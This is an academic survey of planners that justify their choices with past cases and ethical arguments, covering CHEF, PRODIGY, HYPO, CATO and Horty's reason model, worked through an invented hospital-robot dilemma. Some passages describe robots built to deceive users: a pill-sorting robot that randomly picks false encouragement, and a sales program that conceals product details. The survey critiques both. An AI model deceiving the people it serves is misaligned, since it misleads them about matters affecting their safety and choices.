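# Planning systems that justify their choices with past cases and ethical arguments

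## What must a planner do to justify its choices?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can work out what to do before it acts. Such a program, called a planner, finds a sequence of actions that leads from the present state of the world to a goal. Most planners look for a plan that uses little time, fuel or money. When a planner controls a machine that works among people, though, someone may want to know whether a choice was acceptable, and low use of these resources does not show that it was. Researchers from several traditions have worked on storing past decisions to serve as precedents and on setting out ethical arguments for and against each option, both of which might help.

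### Planning

STRIPS is a common way of writing down a planning problem, and *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) gives a compact version of it. A state is the set of facts that hold at some moment, for example that the robot is at the pharmacy. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which add some facts and delete others. It also has a cost. If action *a* is possible in state *s*, the next state is

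(*s* \ DEL(*a*)) ∪ ADD(*a*),

that is, the old facts minus those the action deletes, plus those it adds. A plan is a sequence of actions whose final state contains every fact in the goal. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a plan is optimal if no other plan costs less. *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (2026) splits the problem into a domain, which holds the kinds of action available, and an instance, which holds the particular objects, starting state and goal. One description of what a robot can do therefore serves for every errand.

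A designer could build ethics into the planner by adding "the patient is safe" to the goal, or by putting a heavy cost on breaking a confidence. The designer has to do this explicitly, because anything missing from the goal, the actions and the costs has no effect on the plan.

In an invented example, a hospital robot must deliver a medicine within 7 minutes. In a corridor, it meets a patient who seems to need help (NEED) and asks it not to tell staff (SECRECY). Two of the robot's three options make the delivery late (LATE).

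| Option | Time | NEED | SECRECY | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight on | 6 minutes | Unanswered | Respected | On time |
| Call a nurse, then go on | 8 minutes | A nurse is on the way | Overridden | LATE |
| Stay with the patient | 15 minutes | The robot stays | Respected | LATE |

NEED, SECRECY and LATE are factors, which are features of a situation that count for or against a decision. If the goal is delivery within 7 minutes, only the first option achieves it. If the goal is simply delivery and the planner minimizes time, the first option is still the best because it is the fastest. An ordinary planner therefore drives past the patient in both cases.

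### Cases and arguments

Case-based reasoning starts from what happened before. A case is a stored record of a past situation and what someone decided in it, and a case base is the collection that a system can search. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. Retrieve the stored case or cases most similar to the new problem.
2. Reuse the old solution, changing it where the two situations differ.
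3. Revise the result: try it out, or ask a teacher to judge it, and repair it if it fails.
4. Retain whatever seems likely to help with later problems.

One of their examples is a physician who is reminded by one patient of another, treated two weeks earlier. The physician reuses the earlier diagnosis and treatment, assuming that the symptoms prompted the memory and not the patient's hair colour. Another is a drilling engineer who recognises the readings that came before a blowout and remembers a mistake made that time, so failures are worth storing too. The method is only as good as how it judges similarity. For example, two encounters in a hospital corridor may differ only in whether the patient asked for secrecy.

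A case can also help justify a choice. Aamodt and Plaza mention HYPO, a legal reasoning system from Edwina Rissland's group at the University of Massachusetts. HYPO uses court precedents to build and assess arguments for both parties rather than to find a single answer. A precedent in this sense is a case that someone offers as a reason for deciding a new situation the same way. A stored incident in which a robot called a nurse could therefore give the hospital robot both a way to get a nurse to a corridor and a reason to think it right to do so.

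An argument is a claim together with the reasons for it, and one argument attacks another when it counts against accepting it. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) starts from the idea that a statement is believable if someone can defend it against the arguments that attack it. Dung illustrates this with a mock quarrel between two people whose countries are at war, over who is blocking negotiations. The first blames the other government for refusing to recognise the first speaker's own. The second replies that the refusal is mutual. These two arguments attack each other, so neither side can claim to have won. Then the first speaker calls the other government terrorist, which, if true, would excuse not recognising it. If the second speaker does not reply, the first has the last word and wins.

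An argumentation framework is a set of arguments and the attacks among them. Dung deliberately leaves out what the arguments are about, and formal rules use only the pattern of attacks to determine which arguments to accept. This makes the theory very general. It also means that the terrorism argument wins because nobody answered it, and one good reply could change the result, so much depends on who supplies the arguments.

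In the corridor, the arguments "go straight on, because the medicine is due" and "call a nurse, because the patient seems to need help" attack each other. "Tell no one, because the patient asked" attacks the second. A planner alone cannot use these conflicting arguments, and they do not by themselves make the robot act. The hope in combining the methods is that past cases will supply experience and precedent, argumentation will weigh the conflicting reasons, and the planner will turn the outcome into a course of action the robot can carry out.

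### Explaining a choice and justifying it

An explanation accounts for why a system made a choice, while a justification accounts for why the choice was acceptable by some standard. *Justificatory and Explanatory Argumentation for Committing Agents* (Letia and Groza, 2013) gives the example of a thief who had lost a job and run out of money, which explains the theft but does not justify it. Suppose the hospital robot drives past the patient because its designers considered only how long a plan takes. "It was the quickest plan" is then a true and perhaps complete explanation, but it gives no reason to think it acceptable to leave a person who seemed to need help.

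A decision can also have a good justification that played no part in making it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. In its example, a Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but a corrupt Chancellor might introduce it because it will help a spouse's low-sugar drinks company.

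How much this should worry someone building a planner depends on what "justification" means, and the field uses the word loosely. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, observe that AI researchers have not agreed on definitions of "explanation" or "justification". They quote a survey that describes a justification as showing why a decision is a good one, which may or may not involve showing how the decision came about. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) uses the word the same way. In this sense, the Chancellor's talk of child obesity counts as a justification. Anyone who wants the stated reason to be faithful, meaning that it did determine the choice, is asking for more.

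Knoks and Slavkovik also address what a justification should contain. In a familiar philosophical example they use, you have promised to meet a friend for dinner, and on the way you could save a drowning child. Saving the child is the right thing to do overall, but the promise is still a reason to go to dinner, and it helps explain why you would feel you owe your friend an apology. They conclude that designers should prefer methods that derive an overall verdict from the particular reasons for and against it. For the robot, a decent justification for calling the nurse would give NEED as the reason that prevailed and also list SECRECY and LATE as reasons against the choice.

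A single number is a poor justification for a choice. Knoks and Slavkovik make this complaint about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The only explanation such a program can give for a decision is "it maximized the reward", which they consider uninformative. A planner that can report only a total cost seems open to the same complaint. The problem may be more the adding up than the numbers themselves, since a planner that kept a separate score for each factor could at least show which factors it had traded off against each other.

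### Langley's justified agency

Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, gave an early statement of the aim and defined it using two simpler abilities. A system has explainable agency if it can give the reasons for its activities on request. It has normative agency if it follows its society's norms, including laws, customs and moral rules, as far as possible. It has justified agency if it follows those norms and "explains its activities in those terms".

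Langley gives the example of a driver taking a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. The driver speeds, runs red lights and drives onto the pavement, while taking care not to hit anyone. When asked why afterwards, the driver answers that the friend's life seemed to be in danger and that this mattered more than traffic law. A justified agent may therefore break norms if it can point to a more important one. On Langley's account, the simplest justifications treat norms as hard constraints that left the agent no choice, and better ones describe the trade-off between conflicting norms.

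Langley takes the stricter view that a plausible story made up afterwards does not count as a reason, and that the agent should decide in ways people can follow. As it plans, the agent therefore has to record which alternatives it considered and why it preferred one. When someone asks, it has to retrieve the relevant records and put them into words. Such a memory is much like a case base. Langley points out that work on planning by analogy had already dealt with storing and retrieving past plans, but not so that a system could explain its own choices, and that research on computational argument had not dealt with agents pursuing goals.

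The paper's main hypothesis is that any system with the first two abilities will have the third without extra work. If a norm is just another kind of goal, the system can explain norms the same way it explains goals. Langley reports no experiment but proposes one, in which researchers would add each ability to an existing agent separately, then merge the two and see whether the merged system gives acceptable answers. Langley also allows that norms may differ from goals in ways that undermine the hypothesis.

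The driver's defence depends on the claim that saving a life outranks nearly everything else, which few people would dispute for a ruptured appendix. But in the hospital corridor, people would argue about the ranking itself, so an agent that can only report its ranking would probably do little to justify its choice to them.

*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a system built to put Langley's definition into practice, and the system's behavior shows the difficulty. A simulated robot goes to a shop for a pair of glasses and a watch but can afford only one. One rule requires it to leave with everything its user wants. A higher-priority rule forbids it to leave with anything unpaid for, and satisfying the first rule can never make up for breaking the second. The robot buys the glasses. When someone asks why it did not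 bring everything, the program constructs an alternative in which the robot takes both items and pays only for the watch. It compares the rules broken in each case and replies that the alternative would have broken more important ones.

Kasenberg and colleagues showed transcripts to 89 people recruited online and compared their system with two cruder versions. One gave only general statements about rules and alternatives, and the other stated the rules in something close to raw logic. People found the full system easier to understand than either, and reported a better grasp of how the robot decides. They also trusted it more than the logic version, but its lead in trust over the general version fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The ratings cover only written dialogues in one small scenario, and people may trust a justification even when it is bad.

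When the questioner in the dialogue asks how the alternative would have been worse, the robot replies that leaving with unpaid glasses is worse than leaving without the watch. This answer only restates the priority between the rules in English. The system has no earlier decision to cite and no argument for ranking the rules as it does. Nobody minds the missing justification when the rule forbids theft, but they probably would if the system had to rank SECRECY against NEED.

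### Systems that join some of the parts

*Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* calls for an agent that combines all of these elements, but most projects since have addressed only some of them. In *Principles2Plan* (2025), a user supplies a planning problem and some broad ethical principles, and a language model turns the principles into specific rules. The user corrects and ranks the rules before the planner applies them, then sees the resulting plan next to the one the planner would have produced without them. The comparison shows how the rules changed the plan, but the user has to judge whether the rules were good.

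*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes Jiminy, a moral advisor that uses argument to constrain an artificial agent's choice of action. Software stand-ins for the various stakeholders build arguments from a description of the current situation, and the outcome of their debate determines which actions the agent may take. Jiminy leaves the pursuit of the goal to the agent. MoralDM, a program from 2008, uses cases to reason about moral decisions partly by analogy, but it judges prepared scenarios and does not plan.

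The planner closest to the hospital robot is in *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026), which simulates a rescue vehicle on a grid. A user assigns the vehicle one victim to save before a deadline, and it may come across others on the way. The paper compares several sets of rules for changing the plan during the journey. Its "dutiful" agent turns aside for another victim only if the detour breaks no norm, improves the expected outcome, and leaves enough time to reach the assigned victim. A second agent applies only the first two conditions. In 1,000 random scenarios where entering a hazard zone broke a norm but cost no extra time, the dutiful agent completed 81% of its assigned rescues and the other agent 51%. The dutiful agent also saved more people in all, an average of 1.54 per scenario against 1.36, but those totals include the assigned victim. Without that person, the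 averages are about 0.73 and 0.85, so the dutiful agent saved slightly fewer of the other victims.

These agents consult no past cases and weigh no competing arguments. Their rules are clear enough to apply to the hospital robot. Under the dutiful agent's test, the robot would go straight on, because calling a nurse takes 8 minutes and the limit is 7. If asked why, it could cite its rule. But the rule treats exceeding the limit by one minute the same as exceeding it by an hour, and it ignores what the staff decided the last time a robot met a patient in a corridor.

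## What can a past case contribute to a new plan?

Suppose the hospital robot could look up the last time a robot met a patient in a corridor. It could copy what the earlier robot did, or it could find out why and check whether that reason still applies. Researchers built planners of both kinds in the 1980s and 1990s, mainly to save computing time. The second kind is more useful when a planner must justify its choices, although nobody designed its records with ethics in mind.

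### CHEF

Case-based planning applies the cycle of retrieving, reusing, revising and retaining to plans. Cox, Muñoz-Avila and Bergmann (2006), in *Case-based planning*, credit the first such planner to Hammond (1986), in *CHEF*. The program made up recipes for Chinese dishes, roughly as follows:

1. Compare the request with stored failures, which may warn of a problem to come.
2. Retrieve a plan that worked before. CHEF files each successful plan under the goals it satisfies and the problems it avoids.
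3. Change the plan to fit the new request, using rules about cooking.
4. Carry it out. If it fails, work out how the failure came about, use that explanation to find repair strategies in memory, and apply the best one.
5. Store the repaired plan. Store the failure too, under the features of the world that predict it.

Planners can file plans by goal, but they need to file failures by the danger involved, so that a warning turns up whenever that danger is present, whatever the goal. Suppose the hospital robot takes the lift during a shift change, gets stuck behind a crowd of staff and delivers a medicine late. The planner should file that memory under "lift" and "shift change" rather than "deliver medicine", so that it also finds the warning when the robot might take the lift during a shift change to fetch linen.

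The same arrangement could store ethical warnings. If a patient complained that a robot had reported a fall the patient wanted to keep private, the planner could file the complaint under SECRECY and look for a different plan next time. But this method can learn from an outcome only if the planner counts it as a failure, and a planner ordinarily detects failure by comparing the result with its goals. A robot whose only goal was to deliver medicine on time would store an on-time delivery as a success even if it had driven past a patient in need on the way.

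### Copying a plan and replaying its reasons

CHEF changed the finished recipe where the new request differed from the old one. Planning researchers call this transformational analogy, and Cox and colleagues point out that it suits situations where only the finished plans survive. But a finished plan lists steps without the reasons for them. "Collect the medicine, enter the corridor, call a nurse, go on to the ward" does not show whether the robot called the nurse because the patient looked ill or because the planner happened to try that option first.

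Carbonell (1985), in *Derivational Analogy*, proposed keeping the line of reasoning as well, including each decision and its justification. Veloso and Carbonell (1993), in *Derivational Analogy in PRODIGY*, reported the first full implementation. PRODIGY plans backwards from its goals. It picks an action that would achieve a goal, turns any unmet preconditions of that action into new goals, and backtracks when it gets stuck. Its many choices include which goal to work on next and which action to try. Once it has a plan, it saves the sequence of choices that worked. For each choice, it records the alternatives, why any it tried failed, and the reason for the choice, if there was one.

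To solve a similar problem later, the planner goes through the old decisions in order and checks whether the recorded reasons for each still hold. If they do, it copies the decision. If they don't, it either finds another way to reach the same subgoal or adds steps that make the missing condition true, and then returns to the old plan. When decisions keep failing, it may drop the case.

In Veloso and Carbonell's teaching example, a planner must carry two objects from A to B with a rocket that can't fly back. The planner tries moving the rocket before loading the second object, finds that no action will bring the rocket back, and backtracks to load both objects before flying. The stored case includes this failure and its cause. When the planner later has four objects to carry, it checks the recorded failure and keeps the rocket on the ground until all four are aboard.

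Solving the four-object problem from scratch took 117.5 seconds on average, and replaying the two-object case cut this to 7.75 seconds. Including the 4.5 seconds it took to solve the two-object problem first, the total was 12.25 seconds. This example makes the method look better than it usually would, because the new problem simply extends the old one. In two harder domains, machine scheduling and a robot moving among rooms, replay reduced the search by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, depending on the domain and on how the program measured similarity.

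Now imagine that the hospital robot's case base holds this record of an earlier encounter:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Call a nurse |
| Reasons | The patient seems to need help, and a nurse is free |
| Rejected: go straight on | Leaves the patient's need unanswered |
| Rejected: stay with the patient | Makes the delivery 8 minutes late |

A planner that copied the finished plan might call a nurse for anyone it met in the corridor. With the record, it can check whether the reasons for the plan still apply. If the next patient is only waiting for a relative, the first reason doesn't apply, and the planner has no reason to call a nurse. If no nurse is free, it has to look for someone else. When someone asks why it called a nurse, it can list the reasons it checked and the options it rejected. This is close to the kind of memory Langley wanted.

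Such a record is still better evidence of how the planner decided than of whether it decided well. Veloso and Carbonell's "justifications" are usually facts about the search, such as that loading an object requires the rocket to be at A. These facts explain a decision but don't show that it was acceptable. For some decisions, the program records only that the choice was arbitrary. It also reuses as much of the old solution as the recorded reasons allow, so an arbitrary choice could recur in many plans and come to look like a policy. Veloso and Carbonell describe an alternative that would reopen arbitrary choices, but they had not built it.

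Replay also tests only the reasons recorded in the past case. If the next patient seems to need help and a nurse is free, both tests pass, even if this patient has begged the robot to tell no one. The old record has no entry for SECRECY, which is a new reason against the call.

The better of the two similarity measures in Veloso and Carbonell's experiments could make this worse. It ignores any fact in the starting situation that did not help achieve the goals. In their example, a key counts towards similarity only if the old solution went through the locked door that the key opens. This is sensible for keys, but a plea for secrecy is not a precondition for delivering medicine, so an old encounter with such a plea would match the new encounter no better than one without it. Systems that argue from precedents have to look for these differences.

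### What reuse costs

The original motive for reusing plans was to save time. In *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, Nebel and Koehler (1995) asked whether that saving can be guaranteed. They compared reusing a plan with generating a new one in the worst case, using a simple form of STRIPS, and judged them by how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. For "polynomial" problems, the growth is manageable. For "NP-complete" problems, and for "NP-hard" problems, which are at least as difficult, no known method keeps the growth manageable in every case.

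In general, modifying an old plan is as hard as planning from scratch. It can even be harder if the planner has to keep as much of the old plan as possible. Nebel and Koehler found a class of problems for which planning from scratch is polynomial but this "conservative" modification is NP-complete, even when the old and new problems start from the same state and their goals differ by a single fact. Conservative modification is harder because the planner must find a working plan with the most overlap with the old one, while a planner starting from scratch can stop at any plan that works.

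Reusing an old plan isn't guaranteed to take less computation even if the planner doesn't have to keep as much of it as possible. A class of planning problems that is hard in Nebel and Koehler's sense stays hard when the planner also has a plan for a nearly identical goal. Finding a plan to reuse also takes computation. To compare an old problem with a new one, a program has to decide which old object corresponds to which new one, and finding the best match is NP-hard. Nebel and Koehler show this even for the blocks world, a standard toy domain in which a robot stacks blocks. Finding some plan there is easy, so looking for the best precedent can take longer than solving the problem without one.

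These are worst-case results, and Nebel and Koehler expect reuse to save work in some situations, as it did with the rocket. Cox and colleagues report a later proof that derivational analogy is not conservative in the relevant sense, and conclude that the 1995 results do not apply to it. Their conclusion seems right for the result that modification can be harder than planning. But the finding that reuse isn't guaranteed to save work doesn't depend on conservative modification, so it appears to apply to derivational analogy too.

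A planner that has to justify its choices may have a different reason to be conservative. Staff who saw the robot call a nurse last week will expect it to do the same this week, unless it can point to a difference. Nebel and Koehler similarly allow that, for plans already under way, keeping earlier commitments may be worth the extra computation. But the planner could stay consistent with precedent by keeping only the decision that matters, calling a nurse, and planning the route afresh. This avoids the search for the greatest overlap with the old plan.

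### Language-model agents with memories

Reusing past plans has become popular again in agents built on large language models, which carry out tasks by calling software tools step by step. Without added memory, such an agent starts each task with no record of earlier ones. *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) describes a system that extracts plan templates from an agent's output and reuses them to make the agent cheaper to run. The paper compares this approach to classic case-based planning, which relied on plans that people wrote in a formal language. *ReasoningBank* (2025) describes a memory of general strategies drawn from successes and failures.

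*Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from IBM Research that is closer to CHEF. A language model reads the log of each finished run, traces the outcome back to the decisions that caused it, and writes short tips. One tip is to add a payment method before retrying an online checkout that failed for lack of one. Other tips come from runs that succeeded, either cleanly or inefficiently. The system stores each tip with a description of when to use it and a link to the run it came from. For a new task, it looks for tips from similar tasks and adds them to the agent's instructions.

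Fang and colleagues tested the system on AppWorld, a benchmark whose tasks involve apps such as Spotify and Venmo. On tasks that were not used to produce the tips, the share of scenarios completed rose by up to 14.3 percentage points. On complex tasks it rose by 28.5 points, a relative increase of 149%, which implies a rise from about 19% to about 48%. These figures measure whether the agent completed its tasks. The three categories of tip are success, recovery and efficiency, and none covers reasons why an agent ought not to do something.

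The way the system consolidates its memory would make such reasons awkward to add. To group similar tips, it rewrites "Retrieve Spotify password for john.doe@email.com" as "Retrieve service account credentials". It also deletes the purpose of the request, on the ground that it doesn't change how to fetch a password. But anyone judging whether the agent should fetch a password would want to know whose it was and why the agent was fetching it. When two tips conflict, the system prefers the one from a successful run, so an improper shortcut that succeeded could be repeated in later runs. The link back to the original run is therefore valuable, because someone investigating a tip can recover the details that the summary left out.

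Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning*, tested something closer to a norm. Their system's memory holds background knowledge, rules drawn from past failures, reusable skills, and an ordering of cases by difficulty. They compared it with four ways of prompting the same model without cases, on six types of task with 15 samples each. One task involved a company's document search system with access controls that limit who may see what, and they checked the results for permission violations. On this task, the model with the case memory succeeded on all 15 samples, and the best alternative succeeded on 8.

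This is weak evidence that past cases make agents respect permissions. The evaluation scored written analyses, so the model could describe good access control without having a chance to violate it. The case-based version also had a perfect success rate on all six tasks, and Ma and colleagues attribute part of its advantage to covering the points the evaluator emphasized more fully. The access rules came with the task, so the memory may have helped the model apply them but did not supply a reason for having them.

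An agent can also learn from past cases without retrieving any when it acts. In *Case-Based Calibration of Adaptive Reasoning and Execution for LLM Tool Use*, Pang, Lan and colleagues (2026) used records of past runs to estimate how much reasoning each request needed and which errors were likely, then used those estimates in the training rewards. Their best model scored 88.43% on a test of correct tool use, 5.85 points more than the same model after ordinary fine-tuning. They also report a 26% cut in the average length of its reasoning. The test did not cover ethics, and a model trained this way would be hard to use for justification because the past runs are reflected only in its parameters, so it has no particular precedent to cite.

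### Cases with an ethical verdict

Some earlier systems stored an ethical verdict with each case. *Using CBR for Eliciting Applied Ethics of a Domain* (Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee, 2009) describes a program for selling goods. After each sale, the program turns the customer's feedback into an ethical score, and it repeats an old action only if that action counted as ethical. In the paper's worked example, the program sells an item by concealing details about it. The buyer reports average pleasure of average duration (0.6 × 0.6) and high displeasure of low duration (0.8 × 0.4). The score is 0.36 − 0.32 = 0.04, which counts as "full unethical" on the program's scale.

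The label is plausible, but the arithmetic does not support it. The formula comes from a version of utilitarianism that adds pleasure and subtracts displeasure, so a positive result means the concealment did slightly more good than harm. A delighted buyer who never discovered the concealment would report only pleasure, and the program could then store the trick as ethical and use it again.

In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues took their verdicts from surveys. Their project, based mainly at Georgia Tech, concerns a small humanoid robot that watches an older adult practise sorting pills and comments on the results. Sorting errors can be serious, but a frustrated trainee may give up, so the robot has to choose between an honest assessment and false encouragement.

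The researchers collected 100 responses from the public through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They also invited 30 ethics experts to answer a survey and received 22 valid responses. They turned the public's answers into a set of cases for "folk morality" and the experts' answers into sets for utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, the ethics of care and virtue ethics. Each case covers one kind of situation and gives the probabilities of the possible actions, calculated from the survey.

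Two features describe a situation: whether the person's performance is acceptable or poor, and whether the person is calm or frustrated. Someone must choose one ethical framework for the robot beforehand. The robot observes the two features, finds the nearest case within that framework, and picks an action at random using the probabilities in that case. It then draws a gesture at random. In Chen and colleagues' example, the robot is using the utilitarian cases when a person makes a mistake. The person is calm and performing acceptably overall. The robot draws deception as its action and performs "Happy Motion 1".

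Case-based reasoning adds very little here because two binary features allow only four situations, so the nearest case is the one that matches. If each of the six frameworks has one case per situation, the case base is a table with 24 entries. Chen and colleagues say the design could take more features and the robot could add cases as it works. When they wrote, they were still implementing the system and planning tests with people, so there is no evidence yet of how older adults would respond to it.

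The table is at least easy to inspect. Anyone could open it and see which entry the robot used and what the odds were, which would explain a particular lie quite well. *Robots, Case-based Reasoning, and ChatGPT*, a later abstract by Arkin, Borenstein and colleagues from the same project, contrasts case-based systems with ChatGPT's possible lack of transparency.

The lie is harder to justify. Suppose, hypothetically, that 70% of the answers for some situation favoured false encouragement. The robot could then say that most respondents approved of what it did. This is some evidence that the behaviour is socially acceptable, at least among people like those surveyed. But the robot would tell the truth in the same situation about three times in ten, and it would have to defend that choice by citing the minority. One could argue that choosing at random in these proportions respects disagreement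 by giving each view its share of the decisions. Chen and colleagues vary the gestures at random to keep the robot from becoming repetitive. It is less clear why chance should decide whether a particular person hears the truth. Two trainees who made the same mistake in the same mood could get different answers, and the robot could not cite any difference between them to explain why.

The choice of framework needs a defence too, because the same mistake could lead to honesty under one framework and deception under another. No case in the table is relevant to that choice. The two features also omit things most people would want to consider, such as whether the misplaced pill was a vitamin or a blood thinner. Arkin and colleagues mention surveys that distinguish high-risk from low-risk tasks, so they recognised that danger matters, but it is not one of the two features in the pill-sorting design.

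More features would help with some of this, but the robot would still have the survey respondents' opinions without their reasons. If a trainee asks for the truth, however discouraging, the robot cannot work out whether the request should change its answer, because the table does not record why the respondents favoured encouragement. They may have thought it would keep a frustrated person practising, or they may have thought it was kind. If the case included the first reason, the robot could check whether this trainee was about to give up. Someone could also dispute that reason, for example by replying that a person who wrongly believes the pills are in the right boxes may take the wrong ones.

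## How does a past decision become an argument about a new one?

Court decisions, unlike the pill-sorting robot's cases, usually come with reasons, and lawyers argue about whether those reasons apply to a new dispute. Since the 1980s, researchers in AI and law have written programs that construct arguments in a similar way. Most of these programs are designed for questions with two sides. Here, the question will be whether the hospital robot should call a nurse.

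### Citing a precedent and answering it

HYPO, the program from Rissland's group, deals with American trade secrets law. In a typical dispute, one company (the plaintiff) accuses another (the defendant) of misusing confidential information. According to Heras, Botti and Julián (2009), in *Challenges for a CBR framework for argumentation in open MAS*, HYPO builds arguments in three steps, using the best precedents for each party. Prakken (2025), in *AI & Law models of case-based reasoning and their applications*, gives an example from a book by Kevin Ashley, who developed the program:

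1. The plaintiff cites *Bryce*, a case that an earlier plaintiff won. In both disputes, the plaintiff took security measures and the defendant knew the information was confidential.
2. The defendant distinguishes *Bryce*, which means pointing out differences that matter. In *Bryce*, the defendant had agreed not to disclose the information and the two products were identical. In the present dispute, a competitor could work out the information by taking the product apart. The defendant also offers a counterexample, *Robinson*, which the defendant won. There, as here, the plaintiff had disclosed information during negotiations.
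3. The plaintiff distinguishes *Robinson*. In the present dispute, unlike that one, the plaintiff took security measures and the defendant knew the information was confidential.

HYPO records which side each factor favours, so the defendant can use a difference from the precedent only if it makes the plaintiff's position weaker than it was there. An ordinary similarity score counts every difference against a match, whichever side it favours. If this defendant had also bribed one of the plaintiff's employees, that would be another difference from *Bryce*, but it would not help the defendant because it would strengthen the plaintiff's position.

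Now suppose that the hospital robot's case base holds two decisions by staff, and that the robot meets a patient to whom all three factors apply:

| Situation | For calling a nurse | Against calling | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | NEED | SECRECY | Call, because of NEED |
| Case B | NEED | LATE | Call, because of NEED |
| New patient | NEED | SECRECY, LATE | Undecided |

Someone in favour of calling could cite case A, where staff called a nurse even though the patient had asked them not to. An opponent could argue that case A is different because no delivery was going to be late. The first person could then cite case B, and the opponent could reply that nobody in case B had asked for secrecy.

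Vincent Aleven developed HYPO's best-known successor, CATO, in the 1990s to teach law students how to argue from cases. CATO arranges factors in a hierarchy, which lets a student downplay a distinction between cases. Wyner and Bench-Capon illustrate this in *Argument Schemes for Legal Case-based Reasoning* with a precedent in which the defendant bribed an employee. The defendant in the new case bribed nobody but used deception. Both factors come under "questionable means", so the plaintiff can argue that the difference is unimportant. One factor can also make up for another, as when a plaintiff disclosed secrets to outsiders but restricted what they could do with them.

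Downplaying could help the robot apply a case about a patient who had fallen to a patient with chest pain, since both come under "needs medical help". But it would also let someone treat a grazed knee as equal to chest pain. Wyner and Bench-Capon list the equal strength of factors as an assumption that nobody can challenge within the system, though people arguing about what to do for a patient would want to challenge it.

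Wyner and Bench-Capon also separate two effects of a distinction that CATO treats alike. If the patient in case A had also been bleeding, staff might have overridden the plea for secrecy for that reason, so it would be doubtful whether case A shows that NEED alone outranks SECRECY. If the new situation has an extra factor against calling, such as LATE, the ranking from case A is not in doubt, but it may not be enough to settle the new situation.

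People can also build such arguments for decisions that were not reached by arguing. Prakken describes work that treats a machine-learning program's training data as precedents. In the example, the program predicts that John will remain a customer. The precedent is Maria, who stayed and, like John, had recently visited the company's website. Maria had downloaded software and John had not, but John had downloaded a brochure, so both had shown an interest in the products. The argument may help someone judge the prediction, but the method does not guarantee that the program used any of this reasoning.

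### The reason model

The moves so far produce arguments for both sides but do not show whether a particular decision would go against precedent. The philosopher John Horty tried to define exactly when a decision does so with the reason model, which he developed from an idea of the legal theorist Grant Lamond. The model's main idea, which Horty and Bench-Capon (2012) state in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, is that a court must decide consistently with how earlier courts assessed the balance of reasons.

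Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, gives a compact version of the definitions. A case has three parts, ⟨*X*, *r*, *s*⟩:

- *X* is the set of factors present, each of which favours one side or the other.
- *s* is the outcome, meaning the side that won.
- *r* is a rule of the form *U* → *s*, where the reason *U* is a set of factors in *X* that all favour *s*.

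The rule is a default rule, so it gives a reason to decide for *s*, but a stronger reason can defeat that reason. Case A is ⟨{NEED, SECRECY}, {NEED} → call, call⟩.

Each case ranks some reasons above others. A reason *V* for the winning side outranks a reason *W* for the losing side if *V* includes everything in the reason the decision relied on and all of *W* was present in the case. Case A therefore ranks {NEED} above {SECRECY}, and case B ranks {NEED} above {LATE}. A new decision is permissible if adding it to the case base does not produce two reasons that each outrank the other.

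There is a quick way to check this when the existing cases are consistent. Two opposite decisions contradict each other exactly when the reason for each was also present in the other. For the new patient, four of the possible decisions are:

| Decision | Reason given | Consistent with cases A and B? |
|---|---|---|
| Call | NEED | Yes |
| Do not call | SECRECY | No, contradicts case A |
| Do not call | LATE | No, contradicts case B |
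| Do not call | SECRECY and LATE together | Yes |

The last decision is consistent because neither earlier case contained both SECRECY and LATE. Staff have decided that NEED outweighs each of them separately, but they have never had to compare it with the two combined. The robot may therefore call the nurse or not. If it does not call, it has to give both factors as its reason, because the precedents rule out relying on either one alone.

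A factor that outweighs SECRECY and outweighs LATE doesn't necessarily outweigh the two together. Suppose NEED has a weight of 3, SECRECY 2 and LATE 2. NEED outweighs each of the others alone, as in cases A and B, but together they come to 4 and outweigh it. If LATE has a weight of 0.5 instead, NEED outweighs the pair as well. Both sets of weights fit everything the staff have decided. The reason model itself uses no weights, and Horty and Bench-Capon stress that counting factors would be a mistake, since one factor can outweigh several and the number of factors depends on how an analyst describes the situation.

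Horty and Bench-Capon make the same point about combinations in a reply to Lamond. In Lamond's account, a precedent carries a list of facts that are not enough to defeat its reason, and each later court that follows the precedent adds to the list. Horty and Bench-Capon object that a list of individual facts cannot represent the possibility that two facts from different cases would together defeat the reason. The reason model leaves that possibility open until someone decides it, because its ranking compares sets of factors.

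The robot's decision then becomes a precedent. If it calls, NEED outranks SECRECY and LATE together, and the next robot to meet all three factors has to call. If it does not call because of SECRECY and LATE together, the next robot must not call either. The first planner to face a combination of factors could therefore set policy for a whole hospital. This seems a good reason to have staff review such decisions before other robots treat them as precedents.

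The model also depends heavily on how someone records the reason for a decision. Suppose a patient in visible pain needs help and asks for secrecy, and staff call a nurse. If they record only NEED as the reason, the case applies to later patients who need help but show no pain. If they record both NEED and pain, a later robot can distinguish the case when a patient shows no pain. Horty and Bench-Capon note that a court can cite more factors in this way to constrain future decisions less. They assume that each case has one plain rule, but acknowledge that judges rarely state theirs explicitly. A nurse's note in a hospital log is unlikely to state the rule more clearly.

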